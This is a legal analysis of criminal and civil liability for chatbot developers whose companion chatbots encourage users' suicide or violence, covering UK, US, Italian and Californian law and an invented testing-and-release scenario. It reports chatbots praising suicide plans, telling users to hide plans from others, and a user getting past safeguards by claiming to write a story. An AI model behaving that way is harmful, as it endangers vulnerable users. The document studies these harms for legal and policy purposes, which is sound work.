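Section 247 of the 2026 Act may help investigators sooner. Once it is fully in force, coroners in England and Wales will normally have to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning that a child aged 5 to 17 has died. Ofcom can then order internet services to keep records of the child's online activity. A coroner need not notify Ofcom if such records could have no relevance to the death. The duty would not have helped the lonely man's family, but it could save a child's chat log that a company might otherwise delete.

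### A reply that nobody intended

Extending the Act may not be enough to cover emergent behaviour, because the regulations are about illegal content. Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to certain offences, and encouraging suicide is an offence only if the person intends to encourage it. Nobody intended the chatbot to praise the lonely man's plan. The developer could argue that the reply was terrible but not illegal, and that the developer therefore had no duty to guard against such replies.

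Section 192 of the Online Safety Act partly addresses the problem. When a company judges whether something written by a bot is illegal, it must consider the mental state of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. This works for a fraudster who programs a bot to send scam messages, but it is unclear who that person should be for an ordinary chatbot. The company will find no intention to encourage suicide if it considers its own engineers, but the intention is obvious if it imagines someone who deliberately made the chatbot encourage suicide.

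The second interpretation makes more sense for a safety duty, because the reply is just as dangerous to the user whatever anyone intended. It is harder to defend as a reading of the text, since a court might hesitate to assume an offender who does not exist. In the March debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked the government to promise that its regulations would remove the need to prove human intention for AI-generated content. Section 248 would allow this, because it lets ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot. DCMS lists content that encourages suicide among the dangers it wants to address, so leaving section 192 unchanged would put one of the policy's main aims at risk.

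Removing intention from the definition of illegal content would only change which replies a company has to guard against. It would not make anyone guilty of encouraging suicide, so the prosecutor would still have to charge a separate crime, such as lying to Ofcom about how often those replies occur.

### The GUARD Act

American legislators have been quicker to propose chatbot laws, and had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills at the state level by August 2026 (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). Ambrose warns that conflicting state rules would burden companies without protecting children much better, and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards.

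The best-known federal proposal is Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 30 April 2026, in a 22–0 vote reported by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both houses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

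The bill's criminal provisions apply to a company that acts "knowing or with reckless disregard" of what its chatbot does. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that someone at the company was aware that the chatbot might urge children to harm themselves, but not that anyone foresaw that a child would die.

Suppose a developer releases a companion chatbot in January. In March, its testers simulate long conversations with unhappy 15-year-olds, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in one in 20 conversations. The company leaves it running. If the chatbot encouraged a real child to self-harm in February, that would not satisfy the fault wording unless the company had some earlier warning, but the same reply in April probably would, even though nobody designed the behaviour or could predict which child would receive it. The outcome would depend on the launch review and the test report, as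 it would in a prosecution for reckless homicide.

Like *Rose* in England, the wording gives a developer some reason not to test. Anna could still be guilty through wilful blindness, but Carl would probably escape liability.

The maximum fine is $250,000, and its effect would depend on how courts counted offences. The fine would have little effect on a large developer if releasing one dangerous model were a single offence, but a failure that reached 1,000 children could cost $250 million if each child counted separately. Civil liberties groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. A company unsure what counted as encouragement might become as cautious as the booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

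### What "knowingly train" can mean

As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide. Class A felonies in Tennessee include second-degree murder and carry 15 to 60 years in prison. The legislature replaced the crime with a study before passing the bill. The original wording still deserves attention because other legislators may copy it and because it shows how badly a law written for deliberate acts can fit machine learning.

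Suppose an engineer rewards warm, agreeable replies, and the finished model turns out to encourage suicide in one of every 20 long conversations with suicidal users. Whether she has "knowingly" trained it to do so depends on what she must have known:

- If she only had to know that she was training a model, she is guilty. So is nearly every other engineer whose model ever encourages a suicide, however careful they were.
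- If she had to know that her training would produce a model that sometimes encourages suicide, she is innocent unless earlier tests had taught her this.
- If she had to be training the model for that purpose, she is innocent whatever the tests revealed, and the law would catch almost nobody except a saboteur.

Tennessee's general definition of "knowingly" favours the middle reading, because it covers a person who is aware that his conduct is reasonably certain to cause the result. The defence would answer that training a model *to* do something normally means aiming at it. Someone who trains a dog to fetch has not trained it to scratch the floor, even if she knows that it will scratch the floor. A judge who found both readings reasonable would probably choose the one that favoured the defendant, particularly when the minimum sentence is 15 years.

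Even on the middle reading, the offence would apply at the wrong moment. When the engineer trained the first version, she did not know what it would do. Her managers know after the tests, but keeping a finished model in service is not training it. They would commit the offence only if they trained it further, or trained a successor, with the same rewards, knowing that the result would encourage suicide. The system prompt, stored memory and session limits may contribute as much as training to a failure late in a conversation, but changing them is not training either. The wording therefore does not cover leaving a dangerous product in use, the decision for which a prosecutor would usually have the best evidence.

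As introduced, SB 1493 also prohibited knowingly training AI to provide emotional support or act as a companion. Developers do choose those qualities, so a prosecutor could prove knowledge from a product plan or an advertisement. But that part of the bill would have punished developers equally severely whether their companion was harmless or caused a death.

SB 1815, another unsuccessful Tennessee bill, would have punished the owner of the AI system. Under such a rule, prosecutors don't have to find a guilty engineer, and the rule can cover a service after training has finished. If ownership alone were enough, the owner of the lonely man's chatbot would be guilty however unexpected its reply was and however careful the owner had been. If the owner also had to know about the danger, prosecutors would again need evidence such as test reports and emails. Ownership may also be unclear when one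 company holds the weights and another runs the app. If a badly written system prompt caused the failure, the company that wrote the prompt deserves more blame than the owner of the weights.

### Italy's offence of missing safety measures

Italy has outlined an offence that fits unplanned behaviour better. Its Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, made it a crime to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-generated images, video or audio of them without their consent. It also gave the government 12 months to create further offences by decree. One would punish those who produce, distribute or professionally use AI systems and fail to adopt or update safety measures, if that failure creates a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security.

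The offence could be committed intentionally or negligently. The prosecutor would have to identify a measure that the developer should have adopted, such as testing long conversations or repairing a known weakness, and show that omitting it put people in danger. The prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone died, or that anyone wanted or even noticed the chatbot's behaviour. The words "or update" are useful for chatbots because a safeguard that was adequate at release may become inadequate once the company adds stored memory.

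Carl could be convicted under such a law if a competent manager would have ordered the tests. But a developer that took every reasonably available measure would not be negligent, even if its chatbot still failed in the fifth month. This makes the Italian outline fairer than a literal reading of Kidron's first offence, and harder to evade than an offence that requires knowledge.

The 2025 law does not list the safety measures, so much depends on the decree. A decree that left them undefined would reopen the argument about what a competent developer would have done, and would give developers less warning than criminal law should. The law also requires the government to take account of how much control the accused actually had over the system. This would help a business that rented a model and could not retrain it, but not one that wrote the system prompt telling the chatbot never to end a conversation.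 Italian companies cannot be guilty of crimes in the strict sense, but courts can fine them under a separate system when their managers or staff commit certain offences for the company's benefit. The decree would have to add the new offence to that system for companies to be fined for it.

### California's civil duty

California's SB 243 does not create a crime, but it may influence how a jury judges a criminal case. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots in the state have needed a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it is not human. A person injured by a violation can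 sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, including sustaining a relationship over many interactions. A general chatbot with stored memory might therefore qualify as one, although its developer would probably dispute this. The reminders are one of the few legal safeguards that depend on how long a conversation lasts, but they would not have protected the lonely man because he was an adult.

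SB 243 requires the operator to maintain a protocol but not to guarantee that it will always work, so one harmful reply would not automatically be a breach. An operator with no protocol is plainly in breach. The case is harder when an operator publishes a sensible protocol but its own tests show that the chatbot stops following it after 150 turns. The family would argue that a protocol known to fail in ordinary use is not really one for *preventing* such content, and the operator would answer that the law does not require perfection. The family has the better argument if the failure is frequent and the operator has done nothing about it.

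The prosecutor could use SB 243 as evidence of the standard of care. Because state law required a protocol for suicidal users, an operator could hardly claim that no competent company would have thought about them. But breaching a civil statute does not prove a crime. In California, a killing during a dangerous misdemeanour can be involuntary manslaughter, but a breach of SB 243 is not a misdemeanour, so the prosecutor would have to prove criminal negligence, which is considerably worse than ordinary carelessness. Having no protocol would be strong evidence of it. A protocol that the company had tested, followed and repaired would be good evidence for the defence, even if the chatbot had failed on the night the user died.

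## Linking the developer's fault to the user's act

A prosecutor who charges homicide must prove that the developer's fault caused the death. Even clear proof that managers were reckless or grossly negligent does not establish causation, because in a chatbot case the user commits the final act, as when a lonely man kills himself.

### Factual and legal cause

Conduct is a factual cause of a death if the death would not have happened without it. If the man would have killed himself that night whatever the chatbot wrote, the developer did not cause his death. But hastening a death counts as causing it, so the developer could not disprove causation by showing that he would probably have killed himself a year later.

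A death has many factual causes, including perhaps the friend who recommended the app. Courts use legal cause to decide which of them to blame. In England the defendant's conduct need not be the main cause of the death, but it must have made a "significant contribution", which means more than a negligible one. *R v Wallace* (2018), a Court of Appeal judgment, quotes the law professor John Smith on a case in which builders had cheated an elderly man out of £4,000. The man killed himself in distress, and a coroner held that the builders had unlawfully killed him. He would have lived if they had not cheated him, but Smith doubted that suicide was a response anyone might have expected.

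The argument is about whether the user's act breaks the causal link between the company and the death. The chatbot's reply does not break it, because an intervening act has to be the free choice of a person, and the law treats a chatbot as software.

### A free, deliberate and informed act

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who had asked for "a bit to make him sleep", according to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008). The man injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Asked when a supplier is guilty if the user freely takes the drug himself, it answered: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." A person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal link. The judges quoted the scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging someone to act may make the act much more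 likely but does not cause it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil.

Taken literally, this means that if a chatbot spent every night for five months urging a healthy adult to kill himself, and he did, its developer would not have caused his death. But the Lords recognised exceptions for people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

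The courts have recently interpreted the exception for deception narrowly. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a 69-year-old retired teacher, who changed his will in Field's favour. Field secretly drugged him and tried to make him believe he was developing dementia. Farquhar died after taking whisky and a sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and chose to drink it. Field's secret wish for him to die did not make that choice uninformed. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed and held that *Kennedy* remains good law, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, published on 7 December 2026.

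Field faces a retrial. The Court of Appeal said that the murder charge would be straightforward if prosecutors could prove that he had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, because Farquhar would then not have known how dangerous the whisky was. The same distinction would apply to chatbots. A user who believes the chatbot loves him still knows what suicide is, but a user who mixes two drugs because the chatbot wrongly said it was safe has not chosen to risk his life.

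### When the victim's choice was not free

Berlinah Wallace threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen in 2015. He lost a leg and most of his sight, was paralysed from the neck down and was in constant pain. Fifteen months later, doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge withdrew the murder charge because she thought his decision and the doctors' acts had broken the causal link between the attack and his death. The Court of Appeal reversed her ruling because a jury could find that Wallace had forced on him a choice he would not otherwise have faced. At the retrial, the jury acquitted Wallace of murder but convicted her of the acid attack.

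A chatbot developer has a much stronger defence on causation than Wallace had. She had caused van Dongen's despair through a violent crime, and the court noted that no earlier suicidal tendency "blurred" the connection. Suicidal users are often already in despair when they turn to the chatbot. The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the log showed that a user first mentioned suicide after months of replies that turned him against his friends.

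*R v Rebelo* (2021) is closer to a developer's case because the defendant was a distant seller who wanted nobody to die. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic chemical online as a slimming aid. Eloise Parry, a student with bulimia, took it and died. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter and treated whether she had freely decided to risk death as a question for the jury. In *Field*, however, the same court called *Wallace* and *Rebelo* "difficult cases", so a prosecutor can safely rely on them only as far as they fit the Supreme Court's ruling.

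It also mentioned recent homicide charges over suicides that followed long domestic abuse. Edwards's *Domestic abuse-induced suicide* reports that such suicides now outnumber domestic homicides. These cases resemble long chatbot conversations because the harm builds up over months. Juries can be hard to persuade. In 2025, a jury convicted Ryan Wellings of assaulting and abusing Kiena Dawes but acquitted him of her manslaughter.

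In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld an involuntary manslaughter conviction based on words alone. Michelle Carter, 17, had urged her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, by text to kill himself. In July 2014 he began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. She told him by phone to get back in, and he died. The trial judge based the conviction on her instruction to return to the truck, after Roy had abandoned the attempt, and on her failure to call for help. He did not find that her earlier texts had caused the death.

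A prosecutor should therefore search the chat log for moments when the user hesitated. If the lonely man wrote that he would ring his sister instead, and the chatbot talked him out of it, that reply could matter more than months of flattery. The log would also be better evidence than prosecutors had in *Carter*, where nobody had recorded the call and they relied on a text in which Carter later described it to a friend.

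Other states may not allow such a charge. Under the Model Penal Code, causing a suicide is criminal homicide only if the defendant does so purposely and by force, duress or deception. Pennsylvania has nearly the same rule. Where such a rule applies, a developer that was only reckless cannot be guilty of homicide for a user's suicide, even if causation is clear.

### What makes a user less free

Jurors would have to consider the user's whole situation, including these features of a long conversation.

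| Feature | Why the choice may not have been free | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Age | *Kennedy* makes an exception for the young | The judges set no age limit, and a 17-year-old may understand death as well as an adult |
| Delusion | A user who expects to wake up in another world does not understand that he will die | Many deluded people know exactly what their act will do |
| Dependence | In *Field*, the court noted that Farquhar was not an alcoholic, so addiction had not weakened his ability to choose | The man in *Kennedy* was a drug addict, and the Lords still treated his choice as free |
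| Isolation | Nobody else is there to contradict the chatbot, especially if it has told the user to hide his plans | Lonely adults make legally free decisions every day |
| Repeated encouragement | Pressure can overcome a person's will, as in *Carter* | English law generally treats persuasion as something an adult can resist |

The lonely man was an adult without delusions, so an English prosecutor would probably need psychiatric evidence that illness had seriously impaired his ability to choose. Proof that he was sad and used the chatbot heavily would not be enough.

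### Suicide and two kinds of violence

When a user dies by suicide, prosecutors can also draw on civil law. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held the police responsible, although he was of sound mind, because they had a duty to guard against the very act he committed, and it would make little sense for that act to cancel the duty. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning in a corporate manslaughter case if the judge first accepted that the developer had a duty to protect the user from suicide. No criminal court appears to have applied this reasoning to a chatbot, and the defence would argue that a developer has far less control over a user than a jailer has over a prisoner.

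When a deluded user kills someone else, his illness can help the prosecutor because his act may not count as free. Under the rule quoted in *Wallace*, a third person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal link even if it was foreseeable, but an act that was not free breaks it only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The judgment also cites a Canadian case, *R v Maybin* (2012), in which the court required only the general nature of the act to be foreseeable. If a developer's tests showed that its chatbot confirmed users' beliefs about persecutors, violence against a supposed persecutor might therefore count as foreseeable, even if the developer could not have foreseen who the victim would be.

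According to Prothom Alo, the family of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut retiree killed by her son, alleges in a civil suit that ChatGPT contributed to the murder. The son also killed himself, so no criminal court decided how far he was responsible for his actions. If a killer survives and is convicted of murder, a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a second jury, at the developer's trial, that the killer had not acted freely, whereas a verdict of insanity would be much more useful to the prosecutor.

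The hardest case is a user who had already decided to kill. In England his free act breaks the causal link, so the prosecutor would have to treat the developer as an accomplice, which requires intention. Some American courts are less strict. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot and killed four students with a gun they had bought him, even though he had pleaded guilty to murder. An appeal court had allowed the parents' trials because it thought a jury could find that they could reasonably have foreseen his act. They had seen his violent drawing on the morning of the shooting and, as parents, had a duty to control him. A company that had never read a killer's chats would be in a very different position.

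The prosecutor would also need to show that the chatbot affected the crime. If the killer had chosen his target and bought his gun before he opened the app, the murders would probably have happened anyway. But causation is a separate question for each death. If the chatbot told him when a building would be busiest, and he changed his plan, the advice might be a factual cause of some of the deaths. The Chail case falls between the two kinds of violence because Chail was mentally ill but, on Krook's account, already intent on an assassination. The chatbot's encouragement helped to explain his crime but did not excuse it.

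### From the failing to the death

The prosecution must prove more than that the man would be alive if the chatbot had never existed. In *R v Hughes* (2013), an uninsured driver was driving carefully when a man under the influence of heroin swerved into his van and died. The crash would not have happened if Hughes had stayed at home, but the Supreme Court held that his presence on the road was not a legal cause of the death. To convict him, the prosecution had to prove that some fault in his driving contributed to the death.

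The developer's failing must also have made a difference to the outcome. In *R v Dalloway* (1847), a carter was driving without holding the reins when a small child ran in front of the horse. The judge told the jury to acquit if the carter could not have saved the child even by using the reins. In the lonely man's case, the prosecutor has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had done the particular thing it failed to do.

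Several uncertain steps separate a skipped test from the death. Suppose jurors think it 95 per cent likely that the test would have revealed the danger, 95 per cent likely that the company would then have repaired the model, 90 per cent likely that the repair would have prevented the harmful replies, and 80 per cent likely that the man would then have lived. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance that the test would have saved him is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 per cent. If the fault is instead the lack of a cut-off that would have ended the conversation when he described his plan, only the last two steps apply, and the same figures give a 72 per cent chance. Either probability would be enough in most civil courts but falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

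The company should not be able to break the chain of causation by arguing that it would have ignored a bad test result, since ignoring it would have been another fault. A prosecutor can avoid this argument by charging managers with keeping the model in service after they saw a bad result.

*R v Broughton* (2020) shows how demanding the criminal standard is. Ceon Broughton gave his girlfriend, Louella Fletcher-Michie, a hallucinogenic drug at a music festival and stayed with her for hours as she became gravely ill. A jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter for failing to get her medical help. An expert said she would have had a 90 per cent chance of survival if help had come in time. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The prosecution had to prove that she would have lived with help, not only that he had deprived her of a very good chance of living, and the 10 per cent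 chance that she would have died anyway left a realistic doubt.

Fletcher-Michie's doctors would have been treating a drug reaction, which experts know a good deal about. It is much harder to predict what a suicidal man would have done after a different reply from the chatbot. But *Broughton* does not require a numerical probability, and evidence about the particular person may make jurors sure in a way that a general survival rate could not.

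### What the evidence can settle

Experts can rerun the conversation with the missing safeguard switched on to find out whether the chatbot's reply would have changed, but they cannot test how the user would have responded. After a safer reply, the user might have put the phone down, argued until the chatbot complied, or carried out the act without replying.

The timing of a user's messages can help show whether the chatbot influenced his act. If he wrote that he had changed his mind about his plan, received a reply praising it and died within minutes, the reply probably influenced him. If two weeks and a separate crisis came between the reply and his death, the inference is much weaker. But timing can mislead, because a person who has already decided may ask for approval just before he acts. Investigators should therefore look for evidence outside the chat, such as an appointment he had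 made for the following week, an unsent letter or a conversation with a friend.

The user's history can also help show whether the chatbot caused his act. Earlier attempts at the same act, or a plan made before he first used the chatbot, suggest other causes. A change in him that began with the chatbot's replies and eased whenever he stopped using it would support the prosecution. Even with these facts, a psychiatrist could not honestly be certain about the cause.

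### The developer's usual answers

Developers often argue that the user bypassed the safeguards, as OpenAI did when it blamed Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. This argument is strong if the user spent days defeating careful protections, because such persistence suggests that he had firmly decided to die and that a better safeguard would also have failed. It is weak if he only had to claim that he was writing a story, because any competent developer would expect that trick. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested it. Even a determined attempt to get information from a chatbot does not prove that the user wanted the chatbot to encourage him to die.

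The fact that the user was already at risk of suicide is a poor reason to ignore the company's contribution to his death. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion and died. The court held that violent attackers must take their victims as they find them. If a company knew its product endangered suicidal people, it would be odd to treat it more leniently because one of its victims was suicidal. But the same fact is important as evidence that the user would have died anyway, and the prosecutor has to address it.

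The prosecutor can cite research showing that a suicidal crisis often passes, so a jury should not assume that a man with a plan was bound to carry it out. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. On average 26 years later, about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. But the study covered people who were physically stopped, and after *Broughton* it could not by itself prove that this man would have survived.

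Developers also argue that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. This can be a good answer when the harm is alleged to come from a fact that any search engine would have given him in seconds. The prosecutor would then have to show that the user had looked elsewhere and failed, or that the chatbot adapted the information to his circumstances in a way that mattered. The argument is much weaker in the lonely man's case. He already knew how he meant to die, and the chatbot learned about him over five months and then told him that his plan was a good one, which no search engine would have done.

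## One death judged under each standard

The following case is invented, including its people and figures. A London company is preparing a new version of its companion chatbot app, which does not search the internet or let users share replies. In tests with 5,000 single messages, the new model gives no harmful reply. A tester, Dana, then has another AI model play users at risk of suicide in 400 conversations of 200 turns each. In 12 of them, or 3 per cent, the chatbot ends up encouraging self-harm.

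Dana reports the 12 failures in a memo to Erik, the senior manager in charge of the release. She warns that a user could die and asks for eight weeks to retrain the model. Erik replies that he has read the memo and that the launch date will not change. Company procedure does not require anyone to review his decision, and the company releases the model on 1 July 2026.

Finn, a 22-year-old in Leeds who has had treatment for depression, starts writing to the chatbot that week. Four months later he tells it that he is having second thoughts about killing himself. It praises his plan, and he dies within the hour. For the American offences, suppose that the same thing happens to a user in the United States.

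### What Erik could work out from the memo

The two sets of test results are consistent. The 5,000 clean replies rule out failure rates above about 0.06 per cent for single messages but provide almost no information about long conversations. Twelve failures in 400 long conversations suggest a true rate of between about 1.6 and 5.2 per cent for conversations like Dana's. If 10,000 at-risk users each have one conversation that long every month, and behave like the simulated users, the chatbot will encourage self-harm in about 300 of those conversations a month.

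The defence can fairly object that simulated users may push harder than real ones, and that 200 turns is a small part of a four-month conversation. Neither point helps Erik much, because he had no better estimate and no reason to think the chatbot became safer after turn 200.

### How strong each charge is

The last column of the table contains predictions. No court has decided a case like this one.

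| Charge | Fault required | Best evidence | Best defence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a crime or suicide | Intention to help or encourage | Erik knew that the model sometimes encouraged self-harm | Nobody at the company wanted any user to die | No charge |
| Reckless homicide (US) | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | The memo and Erik's reply | Finn's own act caused his death | Conviction unlikely, and impossible in some states |
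| Gross negligence manslaughter (Erik) | An exceptionally bad failure to guard against a serious and obvious risk of death | Dana's warning that a user could die | Erik had no duty to protect Finn from himself, and did not cause his death | Acquittal, if prosecutors charge him at all |
| Corporate manslaughter | A gross breach in how the company ran its activities, with a substantial part played by senior management | A procedure that let one manager overrule a safety warning | The same two points about duty and causation | The best homicide charge, but more likely to fail than succeed |
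| Product safety offence (section 3 of the 1974 Act) | None, but the company can prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable | The 12 failures and replays of Finn's conversation | The Act does not cover chatbots | Conviction more likely than not, if the court holds that the Act applies |
| Breach of an online safety duty | None for the breach itself | A risk assessment that left the 12 failures unresolved | The Online Safety Act does not cover this app | No breach |
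| GUARD Act offence | Knowledge or reckless disregard | The memo | The bill is not law, and Finn was an adult | No offence |

A prosecutor charging Erik with encouraging suicide could argue that, with 300 harmful conversations a month, he could be virtually certain that the chatbot would encourage somebody. English jurors may treat such foresight as intention. Simons's objection to statistical knowledge would probably defeat this argument, since foreseeing harm to somebody is not the same as intending it.

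Prosecutors could probably prove the fault element of reckless homicide. Erik read that the model could contribute to a death, the risk fell on an identifiable group of vulnerable users, and he took it to meet a launch date. *Rose* would not protect him in England either, because he had read the result. If Dana had written only that long conversations "go wrong", both charges would be much weaker.

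Causation is the main obstacle to every homicide charge. If the retraining would have cut the failures from 12 to 2 in 400, it would have prevented about ten in every 12 harmful conversations. On these figures alone, the chance that it would have prevented Finn's is about 83 per cent. In *Broughton*, a 90 per cent chance of survival was not enough to prove causation, and the 83 per cent does not account for the possibility that Finn would have killed himself anyway. Experts could improve the estimate by replaying his messages on the retrained model. But even with a delay, he would have spent the first eight weeks writing to the older version, which nobody had tested over 200 turns, and the retrained model would have continued from that history.

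The prosecutor also has to prove that Finn's choice was not free. His depression supports this a little, and the final exchange supports it more because he was hesitating, as Conrad Roy was in *Carter*. In states that follow the Model Penal Code's rule on causing suicide, the prosecution would fail even if Finn's choice was not free, because Erik did not act purposely and used no force, duress or deception.

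The charge under section 3 avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on Finn's death. The parties would argue about whether retraining was reasonably practicable, and English courts generally treat a precaution as practicable unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. On the figures above, retraining would have prevented about 250 harmful conversations a month, and an eight-week delay is probably not grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

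The prosecution over Alice Figueiredo's death at Goodmayes Hospital supports this ranking of the charges. It led to convictions for health and safety offences but not for manslaughter. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), the judge thought it very likely that an item staff had failed to keep from her had played more than a minimal part in her death, but could not be sure. The jurors may have acquitted for the same reason, but that is conjecture. The judge fined the NHS trust £565,000, after a one-third reduction for its finances and public role, and gave the ward manager a six-month suspended sentence. A profitable developer could not expect the same reduction. The sentence came more than ten years after the death, and a developer would have replaced its model many times in that period.

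Finn's age matters under the GUARD Act because the Senate committee narrowed the bill. As introduced in October 2025, it covered a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces suicide" by a person of any age, with a maximum fine of $100,000 per offence (Bill Sponsor, *GUARD Act*, 2025). That wording would have fitted Finn's case well. The committee's version raises the maximum fine to $250,000 but covers only a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" (U.S. Senate, *GUARD Act*, 2026). Praising a plan that the user already has may be neither soliciting nor inducing. However, the offence does not require a death, so if the chatbot had also pushed teenagers towards self-harm and Dana had reported it, the company could be guilty even if every teenager survived.

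### If a fix had cut the rate to 2 in 400

Now suppose that Erik grants the eight weeks. The retrained model fails in 2 of 400 new conversations, the company releases it, and Finn still dies. If the retraining had achieved nothing, each of the 14 failures across both rounds of testing would have been equally likely to fall in either round, and the chance of two or fewer falling in the second would be about 1 in 150. The improvement is almost certainly real, provided that Dana used new conversations. A good score on the original 400 would prove little if the engineers had trained the model on them.

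The homicide charges would then almost certainly fail. Erik knew that some risk remained, as Shimmen did when he kicked at the shop window, but he had paid for a serious precaution. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, so on a section 3 charge the company would have to explain why it did not run another round of training. Its defence would probably succeed if it had also watched closely for failures after release.

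If the user were 15, this careful company would be guilty under a literal reading of the GUARD Act, even though it removed five-sixths of the failures, because it knows about the rest. Knowledge alone is enough for the offence, and neither version of the bill contains a defence of having taken reasonable steps. A judge might avoid this result by holding that a chatbot which fails once in 200 hard conversations does not "solicit" minors in the ordinary sense. Adding a due diligence defence to the bill would be more reliable.

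### If monitoring had flagged Finn

In this version, the company's software flags Finn's account nine times in his last month. If nobody reads the flags, Erik's state of mind is unchanged, but the company's failure to monitor them is a second failing, which would strengthen the corporate manslaughter and section 3 charges.

If a reviewer reads Finn's messages and does nothing, the prosecutor can base the case on that failure instead of on the release. Jurors would then decide whether ending the conversation or getting help to Finn would have saved him, rather than whether retraining would have worked. The prosecutor could also argue that a company that sets up a team to find users in danger has taken on some responsibility for the ones it finds. Causation would still be difficult to prove, and the reviewer's inaction does not amount to intending to encourage suicide.

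The facts would also be closer to those at Goodmayes, where staff had recorded at least 18 similar incidents involving one patient in under four months. The judge counted it against the trust that it had ignored employees' concerns and failed to make changes after earlier incidents.

Many companies would have no flags to ignore. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9 per cent of small firms do. A prosecutor has less evidence against companies that don't monitor their systems, even though their users are in more danger.

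### If the memo had never left the testing team

Suppose that Dana's team leader files the memo and Erik never hears of it. The reckless homicide charge would fail in states that require awareness by a senior person. Erik could answer a charge of gross negligence manslaughter as Kuddus did, by proving that nobody had told him. The corporate manslaughter charge would still stand if senior managers had not set up a way for bad results to reach the person deciding on a release. The section 3 charge would hardly change, because the company has to justify its conduct as a whole.

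A judge may not believe a manager who claims ignorance. The ward manager at Goodmayes said he had not known how many incidents went unreported. One expert counted 51 incidents that deserved a formal report, and only six had one. The judge was sure the manager knew more than he admitted, and added that not knowing would have been seriously negligent for someone with his duties, to the point of wilful blindness. *Global-Tech* defines wilful blindness more strictly, requiring a deliberate effort to avoid the truth. The judge's looser use of the term was enough for sentencing, but a prosecutor could not safely rely on it to prove knowledge.

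Legal advice can produce this gap. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend that companies separate red-teaming done for business purposes from red-teaming directed by lawyers. They advise sharing the lawyers' results with as few people as possible, because wide circulation can destroy privilege. This is sound advice about privilege, but a company that followed it carelessly would keep the results from the one manager who could stop the release. Privilege does not protect the facts themselves, so the company could not hide them this way.

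### If nobody had run the long tests

In the last version, the company runs only the 5,000 single-message tests. Finn is in the same danger, but several of the charges are much weaker.

| Standard | Company finds the 3 per cent and releases anyway | Company never runs the long tests | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a crime or suicide | No intention | No intention | Neither |
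| Reckless homicide | Fault probably proved | Fault probably absent | Not testing |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | Fault arguable | *Rose* probably protects the manager | Not testing |
| Corporate manslaughter | Fault likely | The missing test may be the gross breach | Testing |
| Section 3 | The company must justify ignoring the result | The company must justify not testing | Testing and keeping records |
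| Online safety duty, where it applies | Failure to reduce a known risk | The risk assessment is probably inadequate | Testing |
| GUARD Act, if the user is a minor | Knowledge | Probably no fault | Not testing |

Only the online safety duty makes an inadequate assessment a breach in itself, and that breach is not a crime. Italy's planned offence would come closest to making it a crime not to run the missing test. Under corporate manslaughter and section 3, the missing test is evidence of the failing, but the prosecutor must still persuade jurors that a competent company would have run it.

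They may not need much persuading. Krook observes that red-teaming, risk analysis and outside audits are becoming a baseline for the industry. He also thinks it is dangerous to accept that developers can accurately predict the benefits of their products but not the harms. If Finn's developer had forecast how many users would still be writing after four months, it could hardly claim that nobody had thought about conversations that long.

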